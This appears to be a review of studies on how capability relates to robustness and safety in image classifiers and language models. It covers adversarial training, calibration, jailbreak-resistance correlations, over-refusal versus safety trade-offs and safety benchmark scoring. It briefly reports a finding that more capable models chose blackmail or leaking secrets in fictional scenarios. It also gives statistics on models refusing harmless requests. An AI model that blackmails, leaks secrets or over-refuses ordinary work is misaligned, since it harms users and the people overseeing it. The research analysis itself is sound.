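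Ren and colleagues interpret the contrast that way, but for images their explanation is incomplete because the two tests also used different networks. The ImageNet-A networks all had standard training and ranged from very small to very large, so their scores differ mainly because of scale, data and architecture. Of the 64 entries on the PGD list, 52 are ResNets of four types, which Salman's group trained against attackers of many strengths. Among these, lower ImageNet accuracy usually results from training against a stronger attacker, which also helps the network resist PGD. The −41.8% therefore largely reflects the trade-off within each type of network and is poor evidence that a larger or better network is easier to attack.

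Running PGD on the standard networks would not have answered the question either. A standard ResNet-50 already scores zero under an attack half as strong, and if every network scores about zero, the scores vary too little to show a correlation.

The jailbreak tests tried to make models carry out harmful requests, using prompts written by people, prompts written by an attacking language model (TAP), and text found by gradient-based search (GCG). The score is the share of attacks that fail. Across the chat models, its correlations with capability were −31.4%, −42.8% and −28.4%, respectively. With 26 models, chance alone produces a correlation beyond about ±39% one time in twenty, so only the TAP result exceeds what chance would usually produce, and only slightly. The data rule out a strong positive correlation like ANLI's, but they don't show that more capable chat models are easier to jailbreak.

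Among base models, the same three correlations were far more negative, at −79.2%, −78.7% and −61.5%. Even for harmful requests made without any attack, the correlation was −65.5%, compared with −18.2% for chat models. Base models have no training in refusal, and an incapable one may appear to resist only because it can't produce a useful answer. The correlation probably weakens after post-training because developers then decide how much a model should refuse, and their decisions differ.

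### Splitting the Brier score

The calibration rows of the table can be explained without any difference between the models. Both scores come from the same predictions, and the gap between 95.5% and 20.1% follows from the algebra of the Brier score.

Take the version that scores only the answer a model chooses. Let C be the model's confidence in that answer, and let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (C − Z)². Now look only at predictions made with some particular confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. Z² equals Z, because Z is always 0 or 1, so the average of Z² is also a. Multiplying out the square gives

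$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-Z)^2\bigr]=c^2-2ca+a=(c-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

Averaging over all levels of confidence, and writing a(C) for the accuracy at confidence C, gives the split:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-a(C))^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[a(C)\,(1-a(C))\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term doesn't depend on whether the stated confidences match actual accuracy. It is largest, at 0.25, when answers are right half the time, and shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

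Suppose one model always states a confidence of 0.7 and gets 60% of its answers right, while another always states 1.0 and gets 90% right. Both are overconfident by ten points, so both have a calibration term of 0.01. The refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger one, which makes their Brier scores 0.25 and 0.10. The whole difference of 0.15 comes from accuracy, so it would be a mistake to read it as better calibration. Removing the overconfidence entirely would lower either model's score by only 0.01. This is why the Brier score mostly tracks accuracy in a survey of different models.

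Ren and colleagues define the Brier score over every possible answer, so each answer contributes its own refinement term. On four-option questions, if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the sum of these terms falls as accuracy rises from guessing to perfect. It is 0.75 when the model is right a quarter of the time, 0.67 when it is right half the time and 0.19 when it is right nine times in ten. The sum falls even for models that are right less than half the time, although a(1 − a) alone rises with accuracy in that range.

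Their data also contain a check on this explanation. They repeated the analysis after temperature tuning, which rescales all of a model's confidences with a single number and leaves its answers alone. Tuning removes much of the calibration error, so the Brier score should become an even purer measure of accuracy. For chat models the correlation duly rose from 95.5% to 99.9% on MMLU, and from 83.4% to 96.7% on a set of medical exam questions. (For base models it was already above 98% and hardly moved.)

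RMS calibration error has no refinement term, and it correlates much more weakly with accuracy, though the correlation is not low on every dataset. On MMLU, the correlations were 20.1% for chat models and 2.5% for base models. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation for chat models was 47.9%, above the 40% that Ren and colleagues set as the limit for a low correlation. After temperature tuning, the MMLU correlations fell to −8.2% for chat models and −35.9% for base models. More accurate models are sometimes better calibrated, but this depends on the dataset and on whether the confidences have been adjusted.

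### Robust accuracy contains clean accuracy

Robust accuracy has a similar problem. It equals clean accuracy minus boundary error, so any survey that plots robust accuracy against clean accuracy has clean accuracy on both axes. With X for clean accuracy, B for boundary error and Y = X − B for robust accuracy,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)=\operatorname{Var}(X)-\operatorname{Cov}(X,B)$$

If boundary error were uncorrelated with clean accuracy and varied as much across models as clean accuracy does, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy would still be about +0.71. If an attack flipped exactly 45% of every model's correct answers, robust accuracy would be 0.55 times clean accuracy and the correlation would be +1, even though no model resisted the attack better than any other.

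The correlation is still real, and someone who relies on a classifier under attack benefits from every correct answer, whatever the reason for it. But higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model resists attack better. To measure resistance separately, researchers can take only the inputs that a model classified correctly before the attack and calculate the share it still classifies correctly under attack. For the three networks hardened at 4/255 in the RobustBench tables, that share is about 48% for ResNet-18, 55% for ResNet-50 and 56% for Wide ResNet-50-2. The larger networks still do better, but the gap between the largest and smallest is 8 points, compared with 13 in robust accuracy.

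Language benchmarks can have the same flaw. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, an older test of language understanding, and alters the text with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences. Ren and colleagues found a capability correlation of 65.5% for AdvGLUE and 61.7% for the corresponding unaltered questions, so the alterations did not make scores less correlated with general capability. The correlation was lower, at 45.8%, for AdvGLUE++, a stronger version.

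A shared component can also make a correlation negative. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and counts a wrong answer as safe. Since more capable models answer more questions correctly in all subjects, the correlations between capability and WMDP safety scores were between −81% and −88%. Ren and colleagues rightly treat this as a sign that the potential for misuse grows with capability, but the sign of the correlation follows almost directly from how the benchmark assigns points.

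### Eighteen ImageNet networks, 2012 to 2017

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an early survey of 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers, found that the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. The classifiers came from seven families of architecture and ranged from AlexNet (2012, 56.9% accurate) to NASNet (2017, 82.7%). Strong attacks succeeded against these ordinary networks almost every time, so robust accuracy would have been near zero for all of them. Su and colleagues instead measured how large a change the attack needed to succeed. They left out images that a network misclassified from the start, so accuracy was not a component of the robustness score. They got the same result when they repeated the comparison on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

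The more accurate architectures generally needed smaller changes. For an iterative gradient-based attack under the ℓ∞ distance, Su and colleagues fitted this line:

$$\text{smallest successful change}\approx 0.062+0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy})$$

The formula gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, so a change less than a third as large would fool NASNet, the most accurate network. Each halving of the error rate lowers the size of the change needed by 0.02. The pattern was the same for ℓ2 distance and for a robustness estimate that doesn't rely on any particular attack.

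Su and colleagues fitted the line only to the six networks on the frontier of the two scores. None of these six beats another on both scores, so higher accuracy must go with lower robustness among them, and the line slopes downward regardless of how the other twelve networks scored. One of those twelve, a small MobileNet, was only 59.1% accurate and also among the easiest to fool. The survey shows that designers raised accuracy over those five years without making networks harder to attack, and that the most accurate designs were among the most fragile. It does not establish that each gain in accuracy brings a fixed loss of robustness.

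Within a single architecture family, accuracy and robustness rose together. Deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks were more accurate than shallower ones, and it took slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to fool them. The scores traded off only between families. The networks hardened by Salman's group show the opposite pattern because they are grouped by size instead of architecture. Each family contained only three to five networks and the improvement in robustness was small, so the evidence for the within-family result is weaker than the evidence for the trade-off between families. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more for robustness than size. For example, AlexNet and the largest ResNet each have about 60 million parameters, but they were far apart in both accuracy and robustness.

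### Robustness surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys find larger or more capable models doing better, though mostly against milder tests. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They altered the images with colour shifts, geometric overlays, inserted objects and common corruptions such as blur, and also used artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Their measure, the attack success rate, counts only images that the model first classified correctly. (For tests that had no original images to compare, they approximated it from accuracy on a similar set, which they found understates the rate by about three points.)

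Across the 36 models, the average success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but by only 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images. Big models usually also have big training sets, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together. The effect of size hardly changed, at 12.5 points, but the effect of data shrank to 0.5.

The models scatter widely around this trend. The fitted line predicts a success rate of about 30% for a model with 198 million parameters, but a Swin transformer of that size had 16.8%. Its architecture and training thus lowered the rate about as much as a tenfold increase in size would. The more serious limit is that none of the alterations came from gradient-based attacks like PGD, which search for a particular network's weak points. Ren and colleagues' results on ImageNet-A and PGD suggest that models that do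 well on naturally difficult images may not do well against such attacks, and Zimmerli and colleagues propose testing this next.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reports an even tighter relationship for language models. Nine models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, with every question asked in 24 versions that had the same meaning. The versions used paraphrases, different examples in the prompt, random extra characters and changes in the sampling settings. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Task performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

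Some of that link is built in, since a model that answers all 24 versions correctly is automatically consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tried to allow for this with a random baseline, which assumes that a model's errors fall independently on the different versions. Under that assumption, a model that is right 96% of the time would answer all 24 versions correctly for about 38% of questions. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that models classify as positive or negative, performance was 95% to 97% and the baseline was 33% to 54%, while actual consistency was 81% to 94%. However, this baseline is easy to beat because models tend to fail on the same hard questions however someone words them. Consistency would therefore exceed it even in a model with no special resistance to rewording.

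Each data point is a model paired with a dataset, so the 92.4% combines differences between models with differences between easy and hard datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the task drives the result and that the choice of model matters less. Two models with nearly equal performance on the same dataset can still differ greatly in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. This gap counts against the suggestion by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately. They did not test adversarial attacks.

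### Do models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones?

Chat models have to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Refusing such harmless requests is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a trade-off within one model, where stronger safety training makes the model reject more harmful prompts but may also make it reject harmless prompts that resemble them. Two surveys from 2026 looked for the same trade-off across released models and had very different results.

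In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) compared 24 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. They generated new test prompts instead of using public ones, which models may have seen in training. They report that safety and over-refusal were strongly coupled, with models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tending to refuse more of the harmless ones.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost nothing. They tested 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and correlated the share of harmless prompts a model refused with the share of harmful prompts to which it gave an unsafe answer. A trade-off would make this correlation strongly negative, but it was −0.03. Their examples show how varied the models were:

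| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Llama and DeepSeek look like opposite ends of a trade-off, but Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata, a model for Hindi, does badly on both. The scores seem to depend on two traits: how well a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and how suspicious it has to be before it refuses. If models differ mainly in that threshold for refusing, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise and fall together, as Deniz and colleagues found. If they also differ a lot in how well they tell the requests apart, models like Qwen and Airavata hide the trade-off. The correlation across the five models in the table is −0.04, but without Airavata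 it is −0.60.

The choice of prompts probably contributed as well. Deniz and colleagues gave the most weight to prompts on which models disagree, and such prompts bring out differences in how suspicious the models are. Several of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested gave almost no unsafe answers, which left little variation to correlate with over-refusal. Their figures for unsafe answers also depended heavily on which language model judged the responses, whereas their figures for over-refusal did not. Neither study measured every model on the other's prompts, so the disagreement is unresolved. The trade-off seems to be common among released models, though some largely avoid it.

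Size has no consistent effect on refusal. In *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests, Qwen2.5-14B answered harmless prompts more readily than Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama3.2-3B did so more readily than Llama3.2-1B. But Llama3.2-3B, a small model, was also among the best of all those tested. Deniz and colleagues found that safety on new adversarial prompts fell with size in Google's Gemma-3 family, from 93.8% for the one-billion-parameter version to 85.5% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Older public tests showed a gap of only 1.1 points instead of 8.3, because nearly every model scored close to the maximum. The larger versions' readiness to answer harmless prompts and their lower safety scores could belong to the same trade-off if they are less inclined to refuse prompts of any kind.

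### Correlations that depend on the benchmark or the sample

Averaging unlike tests can hide a correlation. Deniz and colleagues compared how models ranked on their new safety prompts and on an average of nine existing safety tests. The two rankings showed almost no agreement (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was −0.016). Seven of the nine tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the other two check its output for harmful language. Models that did well on the new prompts tended to do well on the refusal tests and badly on the language tests. When the average included only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.67.

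This kind of disagreement is widespread. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how benchmarks with the same label rank models, using 56 benchmarks in total. Benchmarks of the same capability ranked models consistently, but among those labelled as tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between pairs were often close to zero or negative. Even well-made benchmarks can disagree in this way, because a word like "bias" can cover several distinct behaviours. A researcher who reports that "safety" rises or falls with capability may therefore get a different answer from another benchmark with the same label.

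*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and judges each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge's correlation with MMLU accuracy was +0.71 when scored by balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, but only +0.16 when scored by the share of safe records correctly judged safe. The correlation was highest, at +0.76, for R-Judge's official score, F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. F1 is also easy to game. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models tested.

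Wang and colleagues also report a trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. In a sample of seven, models that were better at recognising safe records seemed to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, as measured by the AgentHarm benchmark. The correlation was −0.64, but it became +0.02 when the sample grew to 18 models. Drawing seven models at random from the 18 gives a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction about a quarter of the time. Even the larger sample is not stable, since leaving out one developer's models gives a correlation between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

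The link between capability and safety also changed as more models were added. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores on knowledge tests were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Adding newer models, for a total of 40, weakened the correlation to −0.16, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34 as the sample grew from 21 to 41 models.

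Among models from the same developer, these correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between developers. Similarly, Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusals stayed much the same within the Llama and Qwen families over several generations, which they attribute more to post-training than to size.

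## Experiments at fixed model size: what more robustness costs in accuracy

Released models differ in too many ways for a survey of them to show how much robustness reduces accuracy. Researchers therefore keep the architecture and training images the same and change only the training method. They usually find that accuracy falls slightly with the first gains in robustness and more steeply with later ones. Some of this loss comes from imperfect training, and training the same network better removes it.

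### The TRADES objective

TRADES balances clean and robust accuracy with a single weight. For N training images, Zhang and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\,L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)\;+\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output for the input x, a list with one probability for each class. As in plain adversarial training, δᵢ is an alteration from the permitted set 𝒮. The loss L is cross-entropy, which is small when two such lists put their probability on the same class.

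The first term is the ordinary training loss on the unaltered photograph, and the second measures how much the model's output differs between the original and its worst permitted alteration. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises inconsistency rather than error. The two terms are smooth substitutes for clean error and boundary error, which add up to robust error.

Later papers write the weight 1/λ as β. A weight of zero gives ordinary training. At very high weights, consistency matters more than correctness, and a network can be perfectly consistent by giving every photograph the same answer. If the terms counted errors exactly, a weight of 1 would make the objective equal to robust error, and no other weight could yield a more robust network. In practice, robust accuracy keeps rising as the weight increases well beyond 1, because the terms are only substitutes for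 these counts.

During training, the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the photograph. If it started from the photograph itself, the two outputs would be identical and the gradient would be zero, so the attack would have no direction to move in.

### The exchange rate between clean and robust accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of 1/λ, with ε at 0.031 (about 8/255), and tested each network with a twenty-step PGD attack. The table shows seven of the ten settings. Its last column is the clean accuracy lost since the row above, divided by the robust accuracy gained.

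| 1/λ | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean points lost per robust point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.53 | 91.31 | – |
| 0.2 | 37.71 | 89.56 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 44.68 | 87.01 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 48.22 | 85.22 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 49.67 | 83.82 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 50.25 | 82.90 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 50.64 | 81.72 | 3.03 |

Over the full sweep, robust accuracy rises by 24.1 points and clean accuracy falls by 9.6, an average loss of 0.4 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. Boundary error falls by 33.7 points, from 64.8 to 31.1, but the rise in clean error offsets more than a quarter of that improvement.

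The clean accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy gained rises steeply over the sweep, from about a sixth of a point at the start to about three points at the end. The last figure is uncertain because the final step raised robust accuracy by only 0.39 points, and repeated runs varied by about that much. Combining the last two steps gives a more reliable estimate of 2.2 points.

Whether a given price is worth paying depends on how often someone attacks the system. Suppose that an attacker alters a share q of all inputs. Overall accuracy is then (1 − q) times clean accuracy plus q times robust accuracy, so a change in training pays off if

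$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy lost}}{\text{robust accuracy gained}}<\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 pays off if an attacker alters more than about 14% of inputs. Going from 2 to 3 requires about half of them, and going from 4 to 5 requires three quarters. (This treats every mistake as equally serious, and a mistake that an attacker chose may well do more harm.)

PGD is also weaker than AutoAttack, so these figures somewhat overstate robustness. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and measured robust accuracy of 52.1% against a ten-step PGD attack but 47.6% against AutoAttack. If the overestimate differs from one weight to another, the exchange rates between accuracy and robustness would change.

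### Easier images and weaker attackers

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, increasing robustness barely lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ran the same sweep with a small network and an ε of 0.1. Robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% while clean accuracy fell from 99.41% to 99.16%, a loss of about 0.05 clean points per robust point gained. They attribute the small loss to the easier task.

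The accuracy loss on MNIST also depends on the attacker and the network. Tsipras and colleagues used a simple convolutional network that scored 99.31% on clean digits after ordinary training. Plain adversarial training with an ε of 0.1 raised this to 99.36%, but an ε of 0.3 lowered it to 97.37%. Zhang's group trained a larger network with TRADES at an ε of 0.3 and reached 99.48%, compared with 99.50% after ordinary training. Robustness on MNIST therefore does not require the two-point loss that Tsipras and colleagues measured.

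On CIFAR-10 the loss in accuracy was larger and grew steadily with the attacker's strength. Tsipras and colleagues trained one ResNet architecture three ways: on ordinary images, on attacked images, and on batches split evenly between the two. The network trained on ordinary images had a clean accuracy of 92.20% and a robust accuracy below 1% at every ε in the table.

| ε | Clean, half attacked | Clean, all attacked | Robust, half attacked | Robust, all attacked |
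|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.13 | 89.64 | 69.10 | 69.92 |
| 4/255 | 88.27 | 86.54 | 55.60 | 57.79 |
| 8/255 | 84.72 | 79.57 | 37.56 | 41.93 |

Training on attacked images only reduced clean accuracy by 2.6 points at ε = 2/255, 5.7 at 4/255 and 12.6 at 8/255, so each doubling of ε slightly more than doubled the loss. Robust accuracy can't be compared across rows in the same way, because each row uses a different attack. Within the 2/255 row, though, robust accuracy rose by 69 points while clean accuracy fell by only 2.6 points.

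Tsipras and colleagues trained the half-and-half networks to check whether clean accuracy fell only because the networks never saw an ordinary image. Mixing in ordinary images raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy at a similar rate. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by 5.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 4.4, so mixing in ordinary images is much like another way to move along the frontier.

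### Two sweeps from 2026

In the sweep by Ye and colleagues, which covered TRADES weights from 3 to 9, models lost about 1.0 point of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. The corresponding loss in the original sweep was 2.2 points between weights of 3 and 5. The difference may not mean that the tradeoff has shrunk, because the newer figure is uncertain and the two groups used different training recipes.

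In a more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against an ε of 8/255. They picked out the images close to the decision boundary, those that a change of just 0.8/255 could push into the wrong class. They then weakened the training attack to 0.8/255, or removed it, for only these images.

Final robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy rose with the weakened attack. The same change to the remaining images, which lay further from the boundary, greatly reduced robustness. So full-strength attacks on the images near the boundary lowered clean accuracy and added almost no robustness. This is one architecture on one dataset, but it suggests that some of the measured accuracy loss from adversarial training is unnecessary.

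### Small and large training sets

Tsipras and colleagues tested whether adversarial training improves accuracy on unaltered images. It might, because engineers routinely add shifted or recoloured copies of training images so that a network learns to ignore such changes, and attacked copies could serve the same purpose. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with eight broad classes, repeated the training with attackers of several strengths, and measured accuracy on unaltered test images.

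With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. With the full datasets, robust networks were less accurate than ordinary ones, and the gap grew with the strength of the attacker.

Tsipras and colleagues explain why adversarial training can raise accuracy when the training set is small but lower it when the set is large. A small set contains many accidental patterns, and adversarial training disrupts them, which keeps the network from relying on them. A large set lets the network learn faint patterns that do predict the class, but adversarial training discourages it from using those that an attacker could easily reverse. The benefit on small sets was weaker for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, perhaps because ignoring tiny pixel changes matters less for those tasks.

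The experiment is evidence against the idea that the trade-off comes only from having too little data. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove for simple models that extra data can widen the gap in clean performance between robust and standard training, and that the gap never closes if the attacker is strong enough. But the "plentiful" data in the experiment was only one full standard dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with far more images.

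### Robust accuracy peaks before training ends

Longer ordinary training usually doesn't harm a network's test accuracy. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter found that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test images, an effect they called robust overfitting. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), dividing the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

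The table compares the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy to the average over the last five epochs. All figures are percentage accuracies, converted from error rates, and come from plain adversarial training.

| Dataset and attack | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end | Clean, same checkpoint | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
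| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. In the first three rows, clean accuracy rises a little as robust accuracy falls, which looks like a very inefficient trade-off. On CIFAR-10, the extra training gained half a point of clean accuracy and lost 8.2 points of robust accuracy. Changing the TRADES weight loses far less robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy gained. In the last two rows, the extra training lowered both scores. The ImageNet figures are noisy, since clean accuracy swung by about 14 points between the final epochs.

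The remedy is to stop training early. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score would bias that score slightly upward, so Rice, Wong and Kolter held back 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. In a smaller network this gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor wider networks prevented the overfitting, although the wider networks were more robust overall. Other standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. The only clear improvement came from adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, which raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

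Early stopping also explains much of why TRADES, a newer method, had seemed substantially better than plain adversarial training. TRADES's robust accuracy of 56.6% came from a well-timed checkpoint, but it was compared with a plain adversarially trained network that had been overtrained. When Rice, Wong and Kolter stopped plain adversarial training at its best checkpoint, it reached 57.7% against the same kind of attack. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

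### Fine-tuning and robustness to changed data

Networks can also lose a different kind of robustness during training, which is robustness to changes in when or how photographs were collected rather than to attacks. ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 are new test sets that measure this. Researchers built them by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, but nearly every network does worse on them than on the original test images.

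Across networks, accuracy on the new images follows accuracy on the original ones very closely. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted this trend with a straight line after converting each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)). For CIFAR-10 the line is

$$\text{logit}(\text{accuracy on new images})=0.832\times\text{logit}(\text{accuracy on original images})-0.474$$

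A network with 90% accuracy on the original test images should therefore score about 79.5% on CIFAR-10.1, and one with 95% should score about 87.8%. Effective robustness is the number of percentage points by which a network beats this prediction. It is rare, and an earlier survey of 204 ImageNet networks found only a handful that had any.

Andreassen and colleagues took networks already trained on a large dataset, from AlexNet to very large ResNets, and fine-tuned them by continuing their training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They measured effective robustness after every epoch and trained other networks from scratch for comparison. The pretrained networks became effectively robust partway through fine-tuning, especially the larger ones and those pretrained on more varied data, but they had generally lost this advantage by the end. The networks trained from scratch never had much effective robustness.

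Accuracy on the new images kept rising throughout fine-tuning, and only the lead over the trend line disappeared. For example, if a network's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% on the original images and from 83% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10.1, its effective robustness drops from 3.5 points to zero. Stopping early would keep the lead but leave the network less accurate on both sets of images. In adversarial training, by contrast, stopping early prevents a real loss.

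At its peak, however, the network differed in kind from ordinary ones. It correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet test images that every network in the comparison group got wrong. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the advantage through the end of fine-tuning. One was to mix in pretraining images, in case the network was losing the advantage by forgetting. A ResNet-18 then kept 63% accuracy on its original ImageNet task, compared with 39% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it retained no more effective robustness. One large network ended with no lead on ImageNetV2 but kept some of its lead on two other collections, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

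### Methods that improve both scores

Many training methods published since TRADES aim to raise both clean and robust accuracy in the same network. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, changed the consistency term of TRADES to give more weight to images on which the attack does more damage, and also softened the training labels. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained with TRADES reached 85.86% clean accuracy and 54.31% robust accuracy, and their method raised these to 87.65% and 55.15%.

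Papers from 2025 and 2026 report gains of similar size. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* found that successful attacks on adversarially trained networks changed the output less, on average, than failed ones. The images on which attacks succeeded therefore lay too close to the decision boundary, and making their outputs still more stable would do little good. The paper's method, RPAT, adds a training term that encourages the output to change steadily between the original image and the attacked one, so that half of the change has happened by the halfway point.

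Wang and colleagues' experiment suggested weakening the attack on images near the boundary. Their method, RAAT, does this and adds its own consistency term. *Generalist++* (2025) trains one learner on ordinary images and another on attacked ones, and combines what they learn. The table compares each method with plain adversarial training in the same architecture, using AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy.

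| Method, network and data | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAT, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92 | 83.20 | 46.74 | 48.00 |
| RAAT, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92 | 83.69 | 46.74 | 47.94 |
| RAAT, Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49 | 87.54 | 50.96 | 51.76 |
| *Generalist++*, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.02 | 65.48 | 34.96 | 35.88 |
| *Generalist++*, Wide ResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 68.46 | 68.92 | 38.14 | 39.60 |

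Both scores rise in every row, though some of the gains in clean accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance. In a wider set of tests, RPAT's developers added the new term to four existing methods on three datasets under two kinds of attack. Both scores rose in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The exceptions include TRADES on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy fell by 0.15 points, and a method called MART, where clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

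These results are compatible with a trade-off at fixed size. If the older and newer networks also used the same data and compute, the results show that the older ones were not on the frontier, but not how much accuracy a network on the frontier would lose by becoming more robust.

Extra computation complicates the inference. RAAT's additional term requires attacking two altered copies of every training image, and Wang and colleagues list the amount of computation such methods need as a remaining concern. If a gain depends on more computation, the method may have moved to a higher frontier, and the older network may have been close to the best available for its compute budget.

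A weak test can also make a network look more robust in general when it has only become harder for one attack to fool. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a 2021 method called GAIR-AT scored 67.3% against a twenty-step PGD attack, almost ten points above plain adversarial training. Against AutoAttack it scored 46.4%, 7.6 points below plain adversarial training.

### Has the trade-off narrowed?

The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust training has narrowed a little. Zhang's group reached 95.29% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training a Wide ResNet-34-10 in the ordinary way. When Yang and colleagues retrained the model with TRADES, its clean accuracy was 9.4 points lower. In 2025, the best version of RPAT, which also uses a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another, reached 87.57% clean and 55.79% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 7.7 points below that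 of ordinary training, and its robust accuracy is 1.5 points above that of TRADES. Yang and colleagues had already reached almost the same clean accuracy in 2023, with robust accuracy 0.6 points lower than RPAT's, so most of this progress had been made by then.

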